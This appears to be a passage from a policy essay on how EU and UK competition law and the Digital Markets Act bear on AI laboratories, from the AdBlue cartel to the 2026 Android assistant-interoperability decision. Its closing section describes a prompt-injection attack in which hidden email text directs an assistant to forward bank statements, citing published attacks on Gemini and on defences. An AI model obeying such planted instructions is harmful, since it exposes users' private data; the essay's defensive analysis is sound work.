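The companies held regular technical meetings. Between June 2009 and October 2014, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. Together, these figures limit how well a car can clean its exhaust. For example, if a 20-litre tank has to last 10,000 kilometres, the car can use at most 2 litres per 1,000 kilometres, even if 3 litres would clean the exhaust much better. Each company could therefore be fairly sure that its rivals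 would not offer a much cleaner car.

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million, according to its press release, reproduced in EACCNY's *Antitrust*. Daimler would have owed about €727 million, but paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. All three admitted taking part and settled. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before based a cartel decision solely on a limit to technical development. It dropped a second allegation, about particle filters for petrol cars, for lack of evidence.

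The case was separate from the scandal over software that cheated emissions tests, and the Commission did not determine whether the cars met the legal limits. The carmakers could have lost even if their cars had met every limit. Competition might have pushed the companies well above the legal minimum, but by agreeing not to compete on this point, they turned it into a maximum. Customers lost the chance to choose a cleaner car, and regulators, as in the American smog case, probably lost a working example they could have cited.

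The carmakers argued that smaller tanks were meant to make refilling convenient for customers. CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion* reported BMW's complaint that the Commission had entered "uncharted territory" but still calculated the fine using the standards for classic cartels. The case was new, as BMW said, but the treaty has always explicitly prohibited agreements that limit technical development, so the carmakers had some warning.

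Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Uncharted legal territory* (2021) points out that companies cannot escape such a finding by saying they never carried out the agreement. If the bioweapons rule were a restriction by object, the laboratories would therefore be in breach from the day they signed it, even if no model ever failed the test.

*EU and UK fine carmakers millions over recycling cartel* (Ford, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association €458 million over the recycling of old cars. British regulators, who brought a parallel case, found that the companies had also agreed not to advertise that a car was more than 85% recyclable, the share the law required, even if it was, according to Morningstar's *UK CMA fines carmakers GBP78 million over green ad, recycling cartel*. Laboratories would take a similar risk if they agreed not to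 advertise that one model resists misuse better than another, perhaps to avoid a public argument about safety scores.

Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, also exposed the recycling cartel. EU law rewards the first company that confesses, so every member of a secret pact has a reason to report it. A laboratory that regretted joining a slowdown could report it and avoid the fine its rivals would have to pay.

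### Safety floors and safety ceilings

On the day of the 2021 decision, the Commission's competition department wrote to the carmakers about cooperation it saw no reason to act against. This letter, in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), is unusually useful to engineers because it goes through the carmakers' joint projects one by one. The table compares some of them with possible AI equivalents.

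| What the carmakers did | The Commission's view | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote minimum quality requirements for parts | Acceptable, because each company could demand more | A minimum safety test that any laboratory may exceed |
| Built a software platform for AdBlue dosing | Acceptable, because each company configured it for its own cars | A shared misuse filter that each laboratory configures |
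| Discussed a network of refill stations | Acceptable, if they shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form | Combined figures on safety incidents |
| Prepared a joint position on future emissions laws | Acceptable, if they did not use it to coordinate their conduct in the market | A joint proposal for a law on the pace of AI |
| Agreed on tank sizes and refill distances | Unlawful, because it limited competition on cleaner exhaust | A promise that nobody will test more than the law requires |

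A shared minimum standard, which every company must meet and any company may exceed, is therefore much safer legally than a shared maximum. In AI, however, a minimum level of safety may also act as a maximum level of capability, depending on what the test measures.

Suppose one laboratory builds a model that has more knowledge of virology than any other but reliably refuses dangerous requests. The model would fail a test of its knowledge, and the laboratory would gain nothing from its better safeguards. But it would pass a test of how much help an untrained person gets from it. The second test leaves room for companies to compete on safeguards, so it should be easier to defend. It would also have to measure how easily people can get around the safeguards, or a model with a weak filter could pass.

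A coordinated slowdown is harder to present as a minimum safety standard, because it directly limits technical development. The laboratories would argue that the carmakers held back a technology that reduced harm, while a slowdown would hold back one that might cause it. This difference is important, but the laboratories would probably have to make this case under Article 101(3), where they carry the burden of proof.

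### Getting an answer in advance

The 2023 guidelines contain a "soft safe harbour" for standards that pursue sustainability. If a standard meets six conditions, the Commission presumes that it has no significant harmful effect on competition. The process must be open to interested competitors, nobody may force outsiders to comply, and members must remain free to apply a stricter standard. Members may exchange only the sensitive information needed for the standard, and outsiders must have fair access to the result. Finally, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or its members' combined market share must not exceed 20%.

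Three leading laboratories would probably have a combined market share above 20%, so they would have to show that their rule did not make the available models much worse. Their agreement might be ruled out before that test, because the European Commission excludes agreements that limit members' output of the product concerned. But the guidelines treat an agreement to phase out an unsustainable product, such as certain plastics, as a possible standard. The line between phasing out a harmful product and limiting output is unclear, and the bioweapons rule lies close to it. Members would also have to avoid jointly pressuring a competitor to stop selling a non-compliant product, which the guidelines treat as a restriction by object.

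Colangelo (2024) describes the Commission as cautious and close to its traditional position, although it considers a broader range of benefits. A lawyer's column in PYMNTS (2023) reported that some companies had publicly said the guidelines discouraged them from considering any sustainability project with a competitor.

Joint research has its own exemption, which can automatically make an agreement lawful. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, so two laboratories with shares of 15% and 12% would not qualify. Where sales figures are unavailable, authorities can look at research spending and capabilities, according to Mondaq's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines*. A joint research agreement above the limit may still be lawful, but the companies have to assess it themselves. The exemption could cover two smaller developers that jointly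 build a test for bioweapons risks in AI models. It would not cover a promise to withhold models, because that restricts output and is not research.

According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations*, the current rules last 12 years from July 2023, but authorities can withdraw the exemption from an agreement that would substantially restrict competition in innovation. Competitors whose safety research grew into a joint decision about which models to build would risk losing the exemption.

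Companies with a new legal question can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter, and the Commission has specifically offered such guidance on sustainability agreements. The bioweapons rule would be a good candidate for a letter because it is new and its terms are definite. A letter would reassure the laboratories about the Commission's intentions, but it would not bind a court if a customer sued them.

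Encouragement from a politician offers even less protection. During the mad cow crisis of 2001, French farming and slaughterhouse federations agreed on minimum prices for beef, with strong encouragement from the agriculture minister. The Commission fined them anyway, and in 2006 an EU court upheld its finding of a breach. Article 101 still applies when officials merely urge companies to regulate themselves, though not when a law requires the conduct and leaves the companies no room to compete.

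### The British rule for climate agreements

Since leaving the EU, the United Kingdom has applied its own, very similar prohibition, and its courts no longer have to follow new EU judgments. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has used this freedom for environmental agreements. In its 2023 draft guidance, the CMA said it aimed to ensure that competition law is not an "unnecessary barrier" to environmental initiatives. The final version, published that October, treats agreements to combat climate change more generously than the EU does.

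For these agreements, the CMA counts the benefits to all UK consumers, including those who never buy the product. If the virus example were a British climate agreement with the same figures, the CMA would compare €9 billion of benefits with €1.5 billion of costs, and the agreement would easily pass. Companies can also discuss a plan informally with the CMA, which does not expect to fine those that raised it in good faith and followed its advice.

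The guidance doesn't cover the bioweapons rule, because it is limited to environmental agreements and reserves the generous calculation for climate change. But the CMA's reasoning would easily extend to the rule. The CMA made the exception because climate change is an exceptionally large threat whose effects reach far beyond the buyers of any one product, and an engineered pandemic fits that description at least as well.

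### Hua and Belfield's advice, five years on

In 2021 Hua and Belfield had few concerns about carefully structured cooperation, but were more worried by the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival. They warned that companies could break the law just by agreeing to be bound by such a promise, even if no one ever acted on it. They advised OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt it. If companies did later help a leading rival, Hua and Belfield recommended starting early and including enough of the industry to make the race less intense, while leaving enough competition outside the arrangement.

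They also rejected the idea that a rich laboratory could treat a fine as the price of preventing a catastrophe. The Commission can order companies to end an agreement, and can charge them up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day they disobey. The Commission would probably hear about the agreement, because a competitor that had fallen behind would have a motive to complain and might have attended the early discussions.

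Some of the law has changed since Hua and Belfield's 2021 article. They thought that the Commission's flexibility during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it let companies cooperate to supply scarce medicines, might lead to a broader view of exemptions. The 2023 guidelines partly took that broader view by counting collective benefits. But the car emissions decision, a few months after the article, showed that the Commission would fine companies for an agreement about technology alone, and the *Superleague* judgment greatly narrowed the alternative route they had noticed in *Wouters*. Laboratories now have better guidance on sharing a minimum safety test than they did in 2021, but a weaker case for agreeing to slow down together.

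The AI Act, which was only a proposal when the paper was written, has also become law, and it makes private agreements seem less necessary. Laboratories could also ask EU legislators to add the bioweapons test to the Act, which would be legally safer than an agreement with their rivals.

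## What the Digital Markets Act opens, and its security exceptions

The Digital Markets Act binds only companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper can break the Act on its own, for example by letting its own smartwatch use a phone feature that it denies to other watches. This differs from the AdBlue case, in which carmakers broke EU law by agreeing with each other on the size of their tanks.

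### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) lists ten kinds of "core platform service", including operating systems, search engines, web browsers, social networks, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The list does not mention AI models.

A company that provides a listed service becomes a gatekeeper if it meets three requirements. The Commission presumes that it meets them if it passes these thresholds:

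| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
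| Entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

A company that passes the thresholds can still argue that its service is not a gateway. Apple argued this for iMessage, its messaging service, and the European Commission decided in February 2024 not to designate the service, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026). The Commission noted in its annual report that several other services passed the thresholds in 2025 but were not designated because they were not important gateways.

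The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the thresholds, after a market investigation that should take about a year. This power could matter for AI assistants because they can grow quickly. Suppose a laboratory worth €500 billion has an assistant that first passed both user thresholds in 2025. Even if the assistant counted as a listed service, the presumption would not apply until the end of 2027. The Commission could act sooner if it investigated and found that the laboratory would foreseeably become entrenched, but it could then impose only some of the duties, including interoperability.

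In April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 listed services, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The gatekeepers were Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. None of the services was a virtual assistant or a cloud service, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was a gatekeeper.

### Equal access and its limits

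Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to provide interoperability free of charge, both for their operating systems and for their listed virtual assistants. If a phone maker's headphones connect as soon as the user opens their case, other headphones must be able to do the same. But if the phone maker removes the feature from its own headphones, its competitors can no longer claim equal access to it. A gatekeeper that considers a feature too dangerous for any AI assistant can therefore withhold it from competitors by leaving it out of its own assistant.

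The gatekeeper may also take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features. It must justify those measures and, separately, demonstrate that it complies with its duties under the Act. A competitor does not have to prove that its product is harmless before asking for access.

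Suppose a phone's own assistant can read the screen and tap buttons, and a competitor wants the same access for its assistant. The phone maker worries about prompt injection, in which text hidden on a web page tricks an assistant into following an attacker's instructions, such as switching off the phone's security settings. The threat is real, but the phone maker's own assistant may be just as easy to trick. The phone maker could reasonably require every assistant to ask the user before changing a security setting. A ban on competitors' assistants would be much harder to defend, because the milder rule might work as well and the ban would leave the phone maker's own assistant exposed.

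The exception is also narrow. Article 6(7) mentions only integrity, whereas a separate article on messaging services lets gatekeepers protect "integrity, security and privacy". A phone that an attacker controls has surely lost its integrity, and gatekeepers must in any case follow EU data protection, cybersecurity and product safety law when they open their systems. But an assistant that teaches its user to make a pathogen does not damage the phone, so the exception probably does not cover that risk.

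For that kind of danger, the gatekeeper would probably need Article 10, which allows exemptions only on grounds of public health or public security. The gatekeeper has to send the Commission a reasoned request, and the Commission has three months to decide once the request is complete. In urgent cases, the Commission can suspend the duty while it considers the request. It can attach conditions to an exemption and must review the exemption at least once a year.

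The table shows how some typical objections might fare.

| Gatekeeper's objection | Legal route | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants are dangerous in general | Integrity measure | Weak, because it identifies no specific threat or remedy |
| Web pages can trick assistants into changing system settings | Integrity measure | Good support for a confirmation step that applies to every assistant, poor support for a ban on rivals |
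| A rival could copy users' messages to its own servers | Data protection law | Supports consent and limits on use more than a refusal |
| A rival's assistant helps people make pathogens | Public health or security exemption | Plausible with evidence, but the Commission decides |
| Opening the system would cost too much | Temporary suspension | Fails unless exceptional circumstances outside the company's control threaten the viability of its EU business |

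### How the Commission spells out a duty

A duty of equal access leaves many details open, such as how quickly a competitor's watch must connect to a phone. The Commission can settle them in a specification decision within six months of opening the proceeding. It must send the gatekeeper its preliminary findings within the first three months, and it publishes a summary of the proposed measures so that competitors and others can comment. The final measures must be effective and proportionate. The Commission can reopen the case if the facts change materially or the measures do not work. Reopening a case could be useful for AI, because attackers may find a way to exploit an interface that looked safe when the Commission approved it.

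A non-compliance decision, by contrast, finds a breach after an investigation, orders the company to end it and may impose a fine, the European Commission explains. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. A specification decision carries no immediate fine, but a gatekeeper that ignores one risks a non-compliance decision. If a gatekeeper receives three non-compliance decisions within eight years, the Commission can investigate it for systematic non-compliance and may impose structural remedies, such as the sale of part of the business.

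By April 2026 the Commission had opened four specification proceedings and seven non-compliance proceedings. Two of the seven had ended in fines, one for Apple and one for Meta, and neither fine concerned interoperability.

### Apple's iPhones and other companies' watches

The Commission addressed its first two specification decisions to Apple in March 2025. One requires Apple to open iPhone features to other companies' connected devices. For example, competing watches must be able to show iPhone notifications, and other devices must get faster data transfers and easier pairing, according to iphonewalle's *Apple Appeals EU Digital Markets Act Interoperability Rules* (2025). The other covers how Apple handles developers' requests for access to its features. Apple now publishes a tracker of requests from developers who agree to be listed.

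Apple has challenged both decisions. MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025) reports that Apple argues the Commission exceeded its powers, breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and made errors in the technical measures for Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing. At a hearing on its separate challenge to its designation, Apple complained of "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens", according to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court* (2025).

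Apple's main public objection is about privacy. In 2025 it said companies had already asked for the contents of users' notifications and a full history of the Wi-Fi networks stored on their phones, information that Apple itself does not see. A Commission spokesperson replied that "nothing in the DMA requires companies to lower their privacy standards", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Apple challenges legality of Digital Markets Act before European General Court*.

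Notifications show why the two sides disagree. A competitor's watch can display a preview of an encrypted message only if it has the readable text. The watchmaker's app could then copy the text to the company's servers, and Apple could not get it back. But the user chose the watch and presumably wants to read messages on it. Apple could ask for the user's permission and encrypt the connection, and data protection law would limit what the watchmaker may do with the text. The risk justifies conditions on access but is a poor reason to refuse it. Apple also sells watches, so it benefits when competing watches work badly with iPhones.

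Apple has also delayed or withheld features in the EU. In June 2024 it announced that, because of the Act, EU users would not get Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools, or iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control a phone from a Mac, that year. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025. That September Apple said the Act was delaying live translation through its AirPods headphones, and that it had found no secure way to extend iPhone Mirroring to other companies' devices. Live translation arrived in the EU in December, about three months late. Apple also stopped iPhones in the EU from automatically passing saved Wi-Fi networks to Apple Watches, so it no longer had that feature to share.

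These delays hurt customers, but they are weak evidence that interoperability is unsafe, because Apple chose to delay the features and later released two of them without any change in the law. Interoperability can also make phones safer. The Commission reports that developers have used the request process to build apps that can sound an alarm or send an emergency text even when a phone is switched off.

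On 8 July 2026 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld Apple's designation for iOS and the App Store. Apple had also challenged the interoperability duty, but the court ruled that argument inadmissible because the duty was not the legal basis for the designation. The free-software campaign group FSFE welcomed the judgment in its *Legal Corner* (2026) but acknowledged that the court had not ruled on the substance of Article 6(7). Apple's challenges to the two 2025 decisions raise that substance more directly, but no ruling in either had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Apple must comply with both decisions in the meantime unless a court suspends them.

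### Who may receive Google's search data

Search engines use data from their users to improve their results. If 900 of 1,000 people who search for "jaguar speed" click on a page about the animal, the search engine can rank that page higher. A competitor that sees only ten such searches has much less data to work with. Article 6(11) therefore requires a gatekeeper to share data on searches, results and clicks with other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising users' personal data. *Rolling with the Punches* (2026) points out that Google is the only company the Commission has designated for search.

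Google's first offer attracted almost no interest. It removed 90% to 100% of unique search queries and excluded AI chatbots, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. After two years of talks, the Commission set binding terms in July 2026, on the same day as its decision on Android and AI assistants.

AI chatbots now qualify if they offer online search. The provider must have offered search in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. Companies cannot apply if they are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks.

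Recipients may use the data to improve search, including how a chatbot finds web pages to support its answers, but not to train general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind a frontier laboratory's chatbot. Auditors may find this limit hard to check, because a laboratory can use similar language models to rank web pages and to answer questions.

Anonymising search data is difficult because a person's searches can identify them even without a name. In 2006 AOL published millions of searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified one woman from her searches. AOL had kept each user's searches together, whereas Google must separate them and remove account names, internet addresses and exact times. Google must also delete searches that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names and street addresses.

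Each user must also belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same recorded location, language and type of device. If only 400 people in a town search in Estonian on tablets, Google would have to record a larger area as their location or delete their searches. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

Recipients must keep the data separate from their other records and may not pass it on or try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks their safeguards before they get access, again within six months after they start using the data, and then every year. Each recipient can receive data for up to five years, and searches can be shared only once they are at least seven days old.

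Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the measures would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies "without adequate anonymisation" and endanger national security, PPC Land reported. The Commission says it developed the technical safeguards with privacy experts and tested them with Google in several rounds. It will review the measures every two years and can reopen them if outside researchers find a weakness, though recipients would already hold the data by then.

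The decision lets Google assess whether sharing data with a particular company poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks, according to the European Commission. Google can also ask for an Article 10 exemption for that company. It must begin sharing data in January 2027.

### Does the Act reach frontier models?

The Act does not cover frontier models as such. According to a white paper by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), AI providers can become gatekeepers for their AI products only if those products fit an existing category, such as search engines or virtual assistants. A dominant laboratory outside the Act could still face a claim under Article 102, which the EU's top court applied to interoperability in its 2025 Android Auto judgment.

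The Act applies to AI that a gatekeeper builds into a listed service. But a duty to open a phone's functions is very different from a duty to hand over a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training.

| What a competitor might want | Example | Does the Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a phone's functions | Reading the screen or operating other apps | Yes, if the gatekeeper's own services have the same access to a listed operating system |
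| Use of a model | Sending it a question and receiving an answer | In limited cases, such as the models on Android phones that Google must let rival assistants use |
| A copy of the weights | Running or modifying the model on the competitor's own computers | No decision has required it |

The Act defines interoperability as exchanging information through interfaces so that products can work together, which does not normally require a copy of a model's weights. The search decision excludes Google's algorithms and technology from the data Google must share. A competitor might argue that a model is one of the "software features" a gatekeeper uses to provide its service, and so falls under Article 6(7). Even if that argument succeeded, it would more naturally give the competitor use of the model than a copy of it. The difference matters for safety because a company can monitor and cut off someone's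 use of a model, but it cannot take back a copy.

In its April 2026 review, the Commission decided not to amend the Act for now, although many respondents to its consultation wanted broader rules for AI. The Act's list of services still has no category for generative AI, as Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* notes. But the Commission said it would assess whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants.

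The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that only explains a recipe would probably not qualify, but one that also orders the ingredients probably would. As laboratories give their chatbots more tools, more of them will fit the definition, though the underlying model would still not be a listed service.

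### What a designated assistant would have to open

Suppose a laboratory owns both a popular assistant and an online shop, and the Commission designates the assistant. If the assistant can place orders directly with that shop, Article 6(7) would entitle other shops to the same kind of connection, free of charge. The laboratory could not rank its shop's products above similar ones from competitors merely because it owns the shop. Users could choose the assistant's default search engine. They could also export data from their use of the assistant, probably including past conversations, or let another company's assistant receive it continuously.

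Each new connection would also give attackers another way to send the assistant hidden instructions. The integrity exception covers virtual assistants as well as operating systems, so the laboratory could require security tests or ask users to confirm large purchases. It would have to justify those rules, which would be hard if its own shop were exempt from them.

The duty to give businesses access on fair general terms currently covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so designation would not automatically force the laboratory to offer its strongest model to everyone. After a market investigation, the Commission could extend that duty to virtual assistants without new legislation. A laboratory that offered some of its assistant's functions only to approved businesses might then have to defend its selection rules. A model sold separately to vetted security firms would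 be harder to bring under the Act.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

The Commission has moved further on cloud computing than on AI assistants. In November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud services in the EU. On 25 June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should be designated even though they do not meet the numerical thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). TMTPost, a Chinese technology site, reported that one reason was that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in how businesses choose a cloud service.

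Under a draft decision, the Commission would designate AWS and Azure as gatekeepers in November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). By 6 December the Commission had still not announced the designations, although two unnamed sources had told Reuters that it would, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply after designation.

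Both companies sell access to frontier models through their clouds. Designation would bind them as cloud providers but would not bind the laboratories that supply the models. It could make it easier for customers to switch clouds and take their data with them. Anthropic or OpenAI could still decide which clouds may offer their models, unless they had given up that choice in a contract. According to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission is also investigating whether the Act's current duties suit cloud computing, and has signalled that it may make "targeted changes" to them.

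## The 2026 decision opening Android to rival AI assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission told Google how to give competing AI assistants the same access to Android phones that Google's own assistant, Gemini, has. The Commission says about 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone.

Before the decision, ChatGPT and Claude were apps that users downloaded, while Gemini was a feature of the operating system, according to The Next Web's *The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android* (2026). If a friend messaged you asking for your flight number, Gemini could detect the question, find the booking in your email and suggest the answer. A rival assistant would not have access to the message until you opened its app and pasted it in.

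### The eleven features

The decision covers eleven Android features that an assistant needs in order to be started, detect what the user is doing, act, and run well. Google may require certification for five of them.

| Purpose | Feature | What an assistant can do with it | Certification allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever the user is looking at | No |
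| Starting | Always-on wake word | Respond to its name, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to apps' stored data | Search data that apps keep on the phone | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unasked, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Acting | Structured integration | Use functions that other apps offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
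| Acting | Screen automation | Operate an app by imitating the user | Yes |
| Acting | System integration | Change settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Google's on-device models | Use small AI models already on the phone | No |
| Resources | The rival's own on-device models | Run them with the same hardware access as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

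In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) explains how Google kept these features for itself. A long press on the home button opened Google's tools. Detection of "Hey Google" ran on a low-power chip that other companies could not use. Only the default assistant could search the data apps had stored, and a phone could have only one default, so a rival could not have that access alongside Gemini.

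Screen automation probably gives an assistant the most freedom. The assistant looks at an app and operates it as a person would, in a separate window that the user does not have to watch. Under structured integration, the app's developer chooses which tasks to offer. The Commission's description mentions the user's consent but not the developer's, so an assistant might still operate a bank's app even if the bank offers assistants no payment function.

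The duty to share models covers only those that are part of Android, come installed on phones and are already available to other companies. Google must let rivals use these models, such as Gemini Nano, on equal terms. It does not have to share the much larger Gemini models that run on its servers.

Access must also work on Android phones that other companies make. Google may not reserve it for the default assistant or add unnecessary steps for users who choose a rival. When Google adds a function to one of the eleven features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

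Google must make the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

### What changed between April and July

The European Commission published a draft on 27 April 2026 and asked for comments in its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026). The draft listed thirteen features. The Commission counts eleven in the final decision, but Wolters Kluwer counts twelve.

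Eleven is the better count, because the Commission seems to have merged the twelfth feature, "integration with first-party services", into structured integration. That feature would have let a rival assistant fetch information from Google's own services, and the Commission now puts access to Gmail, Calendar and six other Google apps under structured integration. Wolters Kluwer treats the feature as surviving under the name "features for access to resources", but that is the Commission's heading for the last three features in the table, which the draft already listed separately.

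The thirteenth, "proactive suggestions", also survives in part. The draft would have let any app contribute suggestions to the user. Under the final decision, rivals can still build their own version through context-aware intelligence.

The delay matters more to rivals than the count. The draft set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for most of the features used to start an assistant or give it context, and the final decision gave Google seven more months. The decision is also less specific about how Google must provide access. For wake words, the draft required Google to create or open a programming interface, while the decision requires it only to let rivals register their own sound model. Google can therefore choose a safer technical design, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether that design works as well as Gemini's.

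The draft was already vague about performance. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None* points out that the Commission gave Apple explicit speed figures for a Wi-Fi feature but set no comparable figures for wake words on Android. Outsiders will also see fewer progress reports. The draft required Google to supply a public version of every report. Now Google must supply one only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others.

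The largest change is the certification scheme, although the idea of vetting rivals was not new. The draft had sections on integrity and eligibility, which Scott Morton took to mean that Google could limit access to companies that behave responsibly. Apple thought the same draft would prevent effective vetting. The final decision settles this disagreement for five features.

### Who certifies a rival assistant

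Developers can apply for certification from 1 May 2027. Google, or an independent certifier it has approved, must decide within four weeks. A developer who applies on the first day should have a decision by 29 May, about two months before the final deadline for Android 18. If the assistant fails, the developer has those two months to fix the problem and reapply. Services that do not use AI have a separate process.

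Google writes the detailed terms. It must publish a draft by 1 February 2027, so that the Commission and other companies can comment, and the final terms by 1 May. The criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, and Google may not add commercial requirements. They cover three subjects, according to Wolters Kluwer:

- The assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on what the user wants.
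- It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", the dangers that arise when an AI system acts by itself.
- Its developer must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for testing the assistant against them.

The first criterion has little to do with safety. A simple assistant that only sets timers and reads out messages might fail it while being safer than one that can plan a holiday. Its developer might be able to use the separate process, but would need to know which process applies.

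The second is the important one, and its meaning depends on the test. Suppose a certifier tries 100 hidden-instruction attacks on each assistant and requires it to resist at least 98. Developers would know what to aim for, and the Commission could check the results. If Gemini resisted only 95, Google could hardly use that pass mark to exclude a rival that resisted 96. Without a number, Google could reject the rival as insufficiently "hardened", and the rival would have to argue about what the word means.

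Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm to users. Some power of this kind is necessary, because a regulator may be too slow to stop an assistant that is leaking people's messages. But Google is the first to judge the evidence, and it can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Wolters Kluwer notes that Google's existing system for disabling harmful apps has a record of false alarms.

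This is a clear change from the Apple decision on connected devices, in which the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper decide which companies deserved access. Wolters Kluwer calls the two positions contradictory, but suggests that the Commission may see AI agents as a different kind of risk. That explanation seems right, because a badly made assistant can read a notification, open the banking app and act on it, which is more dangerous than a badly made watch leaking the notification.

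The scheme both protects users and gives Google power over its competitors. Google may require certification for nearly every feature that makes an assistant more useful than a chatbot, and attackers would most want to exploit those same features. The terms that Google publishes in February will show which purpose matters more. A published test that Gemini also has to pass would be good evidence that the scheme is meant to protect users.

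### A hidden instruction in an email

Suppose Anna installs a rival assistant on her Android phone and asks it to go through her email and answer anything urgent. One message, apparently from a delivery company, contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward her bank statements to a stranger. This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and can mistake text in the email for the user's instructions.

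Gemini has had the same problem. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), the security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair hid instructions in calendar invitations and emails. When users asked Gemini about their schedules, it followed the hidden instructions, and in some demonstrations it switched on household devices. Google added defences after the researchers reported the problem. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google describes further safeguards it is building into Android for when Gemini acts on a user's behalf.

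**Permission.** Android first asks Anna whether the assistant may read and send her email. She agrees to both because the task requires them. Google can require this step as long as rivals get the same conditions as Gemini. The step would have prevented the harm only if Anna had refused one of the permissions, and then the assistant could not have done the task.

Sending the email through Anna's mail app uses structured integration or screen automation, so Google can demand a certificate. A certifier should have tested the assistant against messages like this one, but a pass means only that the assistant resisted the attacks in the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates for most were near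 zero. A certifier that runs the same fixed test every year would therefore overestimate how safe an assistant is.

**Training.** The assistant now reads the message. A well-trained assistant treats the hidden text as part of the email and does not act on it. Google cannot train a competitor's model, but the certifier can test the result. Training greatly reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser assistant succeeded 23.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 11.2% with them. That November it reported about 1% for a newer model in a different browser test, and warned that this was still a meaningful risk. If a criminal sent such an email to a million users and 1% of the attacks worked, the criminal would obtain the bank statements of 10,000 people.

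**Confirmation.** If the training fails, the assistant prepares an email to the stranger with the statements attached. A confirmation screen showing the recipient and the attachments would give Anna a chance to stop it. Google could probably require rival assistants to show this screen if Gemini had to show it too. The screen would work better if it appeared only for new recipients or sensitive attachments, because Anna would soon start approving messages without reading them if it appeared for all 20 she sends that day.

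Android could also refuse to let an assistant send bank statements to an unknown address. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tested a related idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system turns the user's request into a plan before the model reads any untrusted text, and it controls where each piece of data may go. Text in an email can then change the wording of a reply but cannot add a recipient. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected one.

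| Safeguard | Would it save Anna's statements? | May Google require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to read and send email | Only if she refuses | Yes, on the same terms as for Gemini |
| Certification | It makes a failure less likely | Yes, for acting in other apps |
| The assistant's training | Usually | Only indirectly, by testing the result |
| Confirmation before sending | Yes, if she reads it | Probably, if Gemini has to ask too |
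| A limit enforced by Android | Yes, if it covers this kind of transfer | Probably, if it is necessary and also binds Gemini |

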